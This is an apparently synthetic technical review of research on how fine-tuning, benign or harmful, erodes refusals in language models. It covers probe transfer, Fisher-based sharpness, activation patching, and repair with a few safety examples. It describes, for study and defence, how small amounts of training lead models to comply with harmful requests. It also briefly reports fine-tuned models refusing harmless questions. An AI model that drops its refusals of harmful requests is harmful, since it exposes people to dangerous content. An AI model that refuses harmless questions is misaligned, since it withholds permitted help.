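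Comparing directions can mislead in the opposite way. Llorente-Saguer extracted two harmfulness directions from the same layer of the same models, one from the highest values across all the prompt's tokens and one from the last token. They were 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well when tested on the other's data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* similarly found that the angle between two models' safety directions was a poor guide to whether a probe would still work, so testing the probe directly is better.

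The reading taken before the answer is useful for ranking fine-tunes of the same model, and it needs only one pass over each prompt, with no generated answers and no judge. However, its values can't be compared across models. Qwen3-32B fine-tunes that raised harmful compliance by 11 to 20 points kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation, while some Gemma fine-tunes that raised it by no more than 8 points kept only 0.42 to 0.50. A single passing mark for both models could therefore reject safer fine-tunes and accept less safe ones.

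In models that reason before answering, the template's last token comes before the reasoning rather than the answer. Cao and colleagues tried their method on one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Retention was again close to 1 at the end of the request, but at the end of the template it fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 after training on everyday instructions or code. This training also made the model almost stop reasoning, so they could not tell how much of the change in its behaviour was a loss of refusals.

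## Curvature, activation patching and the recovery of refusals

Probes can show that a fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but not why it stops refusing the harmful ones. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues argued that benign fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in each layer's weights, swapped internal states between models, and repaired fine-tuned models with a few safety examples.

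### A hundred harmless examples

Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which took only about 25 updates, raised harmful compliance on HEx-PHI from 6.2% to 75.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. When trained on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the Llama model still complied with more than half of the requests. LoRA training on 100 examples did not damage either model's safety, but after 5,000 examples the Llama model complied with 44.8% of the requests.

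Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as mild, which is fair for Qwen, whose score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. The Llama model's score fell further, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing gets 25% on this test, so Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing, though its refusals declined more.

The researchers also gave some models extra safety training before the benign fine-tuning. One of these, Align-10k, was trained on about 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal by GPT-4o. Its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 59.6% after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples. The researchers swapped internal states in this version and apparently measured sensitivity in it too, so the results help explain its rise in compliance, not the larger rise in the standard model.

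### Measuring sharpness with the Fisher matrix

To measure sensitivity, Guo and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal. For each pair, they calculated the gradient *g* of the refusal's log-probability with respect to one weight matrix. The gradient records how much the log-probability would change if each weight moved slightly. The empirical Fisher matrix averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

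$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, is

$$\lambda = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2.$$

Sharpness is the average squared rate at which the refusals' log-probabilities change when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. For example, if a model has two weights and the gradients for two refusals are (3, 0) and (0, 1), moving the first weight gives an average of (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and moving the second gives 0.5. The first weight is the most sensitive direction, so the sharpness is 4.5.

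The true Fisher matrix *F*, which the empirical one is meant to approximate, relates changes in the weights to changes in behaviour. If the weights change by a small Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new models is about ½Δᵀ*F*Δ. When the sharpness rises by a factor of 11.2, a weight change about 3.3 times smaller (√11.2) is enough to produce the same divergence.

Guo and colleagues report that rise for one matrix in the last layer, the one that produces the MLP's output. In the middle layers, sharpness fell. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions, gave it the same 100 Alpaca examples, and measured the sharpness for the correct answers. In the last layer, it rose by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that fine-tuning made the refusal pathway fragile near the output and left the knowledge pathway mostly unchanged.

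### Sharper, or only less likely to refuse

The true Fisher matrix uses answers sampled from the model, while the empirical one uses fixed texts chosen by the researcher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that the empirical matrix does not generally capture curvature. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) suggests that the empirical matrix may instead succeed in some training methods because it damps noisy gradients.

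A case with two tokens shows what can go wrong. Let *p* be the probability of the refusal token. The gradient of log *p* with respect to that token's logit is 1 − *p*, so the empirical Fisher value is (1 − *p*)², while the true one is *p*(1 − *p*):

| Probability of the refusal token | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.967 | 0.0011 | 0.032 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
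| 0.10 | 0.810 | 0.090 |

If the probability of refusal drops from 99% to 96.7%, the empirical value becomes about 11 times larger. The true curvature is the same at 90% and 10%, but the empirical value is 81 times higher at 10%. The empirical value therefore rises whenever refusals become less likely, which has to happen when a model stops refusing. Much of the 11.2-fold increase could simply reflect the drop in refusals it is supposed to explain.

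The choice of prompts adds to this worry because the 100 refusals came from Align-10k's own training set. A model trained on a set of refusals predicts them very well, so its gradients on them are tiny. Guo and colleagues found that the extra safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold across most layers. The comparison model seems to be the standard Llama Instruct model, which refused about 94% of HEx-PHI requests. If so, a model with about a hundred times the sharpness still refused almost all of these requests, probably just in different words from GPT-4o's.

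The high sharpness after fine-tuning also can't explain why the refusals were so easy to lose at the beginning, because sharpness was low before fine-tuning and the refusals failed during it.

The error explanation doesn't account for the fall in sharpness in the middle layers. If the refusals had only become less likely, we would expect larger gradients there too. This is a reason to take the location of the increase seriously, if not its size. Reporting the loss on the refusals alongside the sharpness, or sampling refusals from each model, would help show how much of the increase comes from error.

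Guo and colleagues also report that safety depends on fewer directions than knowledge does. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. But GPT-4o's refusals probably share much of their wording, and similar texts have similar gradients. If all 100 gradients were identical, the largest eigenvalue would make up 100% of the sum, whatever the texts were about.

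### Reading each layer's preference

The sharpness results describe the weights. To see what the model computes, Guo and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which turns the state after each layer into scores for the next token, as Weng and colleagues' measure does. For each layer *ℓ*, they compared the highest score in a set of refusal tokens *R* with the highest in a set of compliance tokens *C*:

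$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t)$$

A positive margin favours refusal. In Align-10k, the margin became positive in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, and the margin never became positive. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survived and a stronger signal overrode it.

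The margin supports the second half of that sentence better than the first. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rise in one token's score matters only if other tokens' scores rise less. The refusal score might also rise on harmless prompts, since many ordinary answers start with the same words as refusals. The researchers describe this measurement only for harmful prompts. The frozen probes in Cao and colleagues' study are better evidence that some information about harm survived, because they compare harmful prompts with harmless ones.

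The logit lens also tends to show information late. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared it with adding a direction to a model's states to change its answer. In tasks where the lens showed the answer at all, it did so only 10 to 25 layers after the layer where adding the direction worked best. For a country's capital in an aligned Llama model, the direction worked best at about layer 5, and the lens showed the answer at about layer 30. A refusal signal that the lens first shows near the output may therefore have formed much earlier.

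### Swapping states between two models

Unlike the logit lens, which only reads a model's internal states, activation patching changes them by saving a state from one run and inserting it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what it tests. Inserting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the intact state was necessary.

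They usually have one model and two prompts in mind. Guo and colleagues used one prompt and two models, Align-10k and its fine-tuned version. They replaced the state at the position where the model predicts its first answer token, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in the final margin the swap transferred:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{receiver}}}{m^{\text{donor}} - m^{\text{receiver}}}$$

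If the fine-tuned model has a margin of −4 and Align-10k has a margin of +6, a patch that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to +1 closes 5 points of the 10-point gap, an effect of 50%.

The effect was larger in deeper layers. Inserting Align-10k's final-layer state restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse swap made Align-10k's own margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

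### Why the last patch had to work

That conclusion doesn't follow. After the last layer, only a normalization and one matrix multiplication remain before the token scores. If those steps were identical in the two models, inserting Align-10k's final state would reproduce its scores exactly, and the effect would be 100%, even if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer. The 96.9% therefore shows mainly that 25 updates hardly altered the final steps.

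Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If random words replace the prompt, restoring the neuron's saved value is enough to bring back "Prize", because that value already contains the result of the copying, which was just as necessary. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly describes the main state at the last token as a full bottleneck, since every update to that position passes through it.

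The patches at earlier layers are more informative. If inserting Align-10k's state after layer 20 restores little of the margin, something in the last 12 layers must be pushing the model back toward compliance. Those layers' weights may have changed, or they may be using the states of earlier tokens, which the patch doesn't change. This result would be evidence that late processing matters, but it wouldn't single out the last layer. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the fine-tunes that lost refusals had already diverged from the others halfway through.

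A more direct test would be to put Align-10k's last-layer MLP weights into the fine-tuned model, leave its other weights unchanged and see whether it refuses again. Swapping each layer's weights in turn would show where the damage is without also transferring what Align-10k's earlier layers computed.

The margin also covers only the first token of the answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful code and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the probability that the answer would start with a refusal was above 90%, but the model still went on to write harmful content in 22 of those cases. A restored margin therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse throughout its answer, although a model trained on benign data may be more likely to keep refusing.

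### Recovery with ten examples, or with two words

Guo and colleagues then tried to bring the refusals back. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% in both model families, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They also made the models start every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which required no training. This lowered harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in Align-10k and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version whose extra safety training had used only 256 examples.

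Recovering refusals with a prefix is no evidence that anything from alignment survived. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. But the phrase supplies the decision to refuse, and the model only has to continue the refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that an opening apology has the same effect on a pretrained Llama-2, which never had safety training.

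The recovery with ten examples is a more serious argument that the safety mechanisms survived. With the recovery settings that Guo and colleagues list, training on ten examples takes about 10 updates, at a fifth of the learning rate used for the 25 updates of benign fine-tuning. If they used Adam, the usual optimizer, each weight could move only about a twelfth as far as it had during the benign fine-tuning. If a much smaller change undoes the damage, most of what the model needs to refuse was probably still in place.

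It may only have been in place in the sense that refusing is easy to learn. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired models with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They selected it from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times. It worked after benign training on database queries, and it worked just as well after training on 100 openly harmful answers. These are the rates of harmful compliance:

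| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmful data, then repair | After database queries, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% | 18.5% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 34.5% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |

So fast recovery can't show that the training data were benign. Either the mechanism survives both kinds of training, or recovery is fast whether it survives or not. The repaired models also complied less than they had before any fine-tuning. Uncovering an old mechanism should only restore a model's original behavior, so the repair must also have taught it something new.

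Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a hidden mechanism. They found that the gradients from safety examples lie mostly in a few directions, and that the main ones point almost opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. Brief training along those directions can therefore cancel the effect of the harmful training. The repaired Llama-2 model scored 7.16 out of 10 on ordinary requests, the same as the original, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues report no test of harmless requests after their repair, but they do report that accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points in one repaired Llama model and by 13.0 in the corresponding Qwen model.

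### The control that would tell

The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse. A researcher could train the pretrained Llama to follow instructions using data with all refusals removed, then give it the same benign fine-tuning and the same ten safety examples. If it needed hundreds of examples to match the recovered model's refusals, something specific to refusal must have survived the benign fine-tuning in the recovered model. If ten were enough, the recovery would only show that refusals are quick to learn.

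Both models would also need to be tested on harmless requests that look dangerous, and on kinds of harm that the ten examples don't mention. A model that has learned a phrase would probably apply it too widely or too narrowly.

It would not be very surprising if the control learned quickly. Weng and colleagues found that pretrained models already separate harmful from harmless requests, so ten examples might be enough to teach the control to refuse the harmful ones. This result would fit part of Guo and colleagues' account, in which the representations survive but the route from them to a refusal breaks. But it would mean that the ten examples had built a new route, which a developer could not count on to cover the same requests as the old one.

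### Three different measures of curvature

Guo and colleagues' sharp increase seems to contradict Bach and colleagues, who found that curvature on harmful text hardly changed. The two studies have little in common beyond the word:

| | Bach and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | HEx-PHI, apparently without refusals | Harmful prompts with refusals |
| Weights | Attention and MLP layers together | One matrix at a time |
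| Direction | Two randomly scaled gradients | The most sensitive direction |
| Quantity | Pattern of curvature over a grid | Size of the largest eigenvalue |
| Usual training | LoRA on about 15,000 Dolly examples | All weights on 100 Alpaca examples |

Both results could hold in the same model simply because they concern different quantities. StructDiff ignores scale, so it would be exactly 0% if fine-tuning had multiplied the curvature by 11.2 at every point of Bach and colleagues' grid. The matrix with the 11.2-fold increase also has only about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model, so a change confined to it could easily go unnoticed along two directions spread across all the layers. In addition, LoRA didn't train that matrix in Bach and colleagues' standard setup, which put adapters only on attention weights.

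The two studies therefore can't confirm each other either. Comparing them would require calculating both measures on the same pair of models, for both refusals and compliant answers.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives curvature yet another role. It concerns the curvature of the benign training loss, which can bend the path of training toward weights that matter for safety, even when the first updates avoid them. A simplified version of the argument shows where its main result comes from. If the weights start with no movement in a sensitive direction but accelerate toward it at a steady rate *a*, they have moved ½*at*² after time *t*. With sharpness *λ* in that direction, the loss of alignment is about

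$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}at^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda a^2 t^4.$$

The theory predicts that damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, and damage should start slowly and then grow fast. But in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, harmful compliance rose by 9 of its eventual 22 points in the first eighth of training, when fourth-power growth would have produced about 0.02% of the final damage. This doesn't refute the theory, because compliance can jump after a small change in probabilities, but it suggests that the slow start is very short or that the first updates don't avoid the sensitive directions.

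### When the training data are harmful

Most of the evidence that safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning comes from benign fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 trained models on harmful answers and found that the internal directions themselves changed.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 10 harmful examples. They describe refusal by a cone, which contains every combination of a few refusal directions with weights that aren't negative. Their alignment score is the cosine between a harmful prompt's internal state and its projection onto the space those directions span. During training, it fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41%. They also extracted a new set of directions from the fine-tuned model and measured the drift between the two spaces:

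$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\varphi_j$$

Here *k* is the number of directions and the *φ_j* are the angles between the spaces. Drift rose from 0 to 0.31, so the average cosine was 0.69. If all the angles were equal, each would be about 46°.

These numbers are hard to compare with those of other studies for two reasons. An alignment of 0.91 means that 83% of the state's squared length lies within what appear to be four directions out of 4,096. That seems too much for refusal alone, so the directions may include something that all prompts share. The detailed measurements also come from ReFT, a method that freezes the weights and trains direct edits to the internal states, so it moves those states by design. However, Asif and Amiri report a similar decline with LoRA, which makes it less likely that ReFT alone is responsible.

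Their defence, RefusalGuard, penalizes edits along the refusal directions. With stronger penalties, drift fell from 0.31 to 0.05 and harmful compliance from 41% to 7%, while the score on useful tasks dropped only from 0.781 to 0.749. This is better evidence that drift causes harmful compliance than a correlation between the two, because the researchers reduced drift and compliance fell. Penalizing an equal number of random directions would show whether the effect depends on the refusal directions or whether any such restriction makes harmful training less effective.

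The location of the damage also differs from the one Guo and colleagues describe. Asif and Amiri list drift for five layers, from 8 to 24, and it was greatest at layer 16, halfway through the model.

Tian and colleagues used a larger harmful dataset, 300 requests with compliant answers, to fine-tune five models that can write code. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54.4°, and by 69° in Llama-3.1-8B. It turned by only 20.4° with their defence, SafeHold, which trains the model on eight safety prompts alongside the harmful data.

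A turn of 54.4° doesn't prove that the mechanism is broken, since Llorente-Saguer found two directions 73° apart in the same model that both worked. New probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in the three models tested, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, even though those models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests on one test. Tian and colleagues point out that a newly fitted probe can't prove that the original mechanism is unchanged.

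Oddly, after the harmful training, the models refused an average of 59% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 4%. If the judge labelled these answers correctly, the models could still refuse but no longer did so in response to harm. Measuring only how often they complied with harmful requests would not have revealed this.

### How much the type of data explains

It is tempting to conclude that benign training breaks the link to refusal and harmful training breaks the representation. There is a plausible reason for a difference, because harmful examples train the model directly on how it processes harmful requests, while benign examples affect that processing only indirectly. But the evidence doesn't divide so neatly:

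| Training data | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Cao and colleagues: frozen probes work as before | Cao and colleagues: frozen probes lose most of the separation where refusal weakens |
| Harmful | Zhao and colleagues: signal of harmfulness hardly changes | Tian and colleagues: new probes still work, although the direction turns |

The studies seem to conflict partly because they read the model's state in different places, and because some fitted a new probe while others kept the old one. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) also reports that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, which typically uses benign data, and that it drifts most sharply at the beginning.

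Another possible explanation is that the directions move further in models that have lost more refusals, whatever the training data. Asif and Amiri found that LoRA training on harmful examples raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench to 70.5%, compared with 35% to 37% after benign training on math, medical questions or general instructions. They conclude that benign training interferes with the same internal structure, but they report only behaviour for those runs.

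Researchers could test this with Guo and colleagues' models, because 100 harmless examples brought one of them to 75.4% compliance, about the level that others reached with harmful data. They could train the same Llama on harmful examples until it complies equally often, then measure the angle and apply the frozen probe at both positions in both versions. If the directions had turned equally far, the type of data would matter only through how much damage it does.
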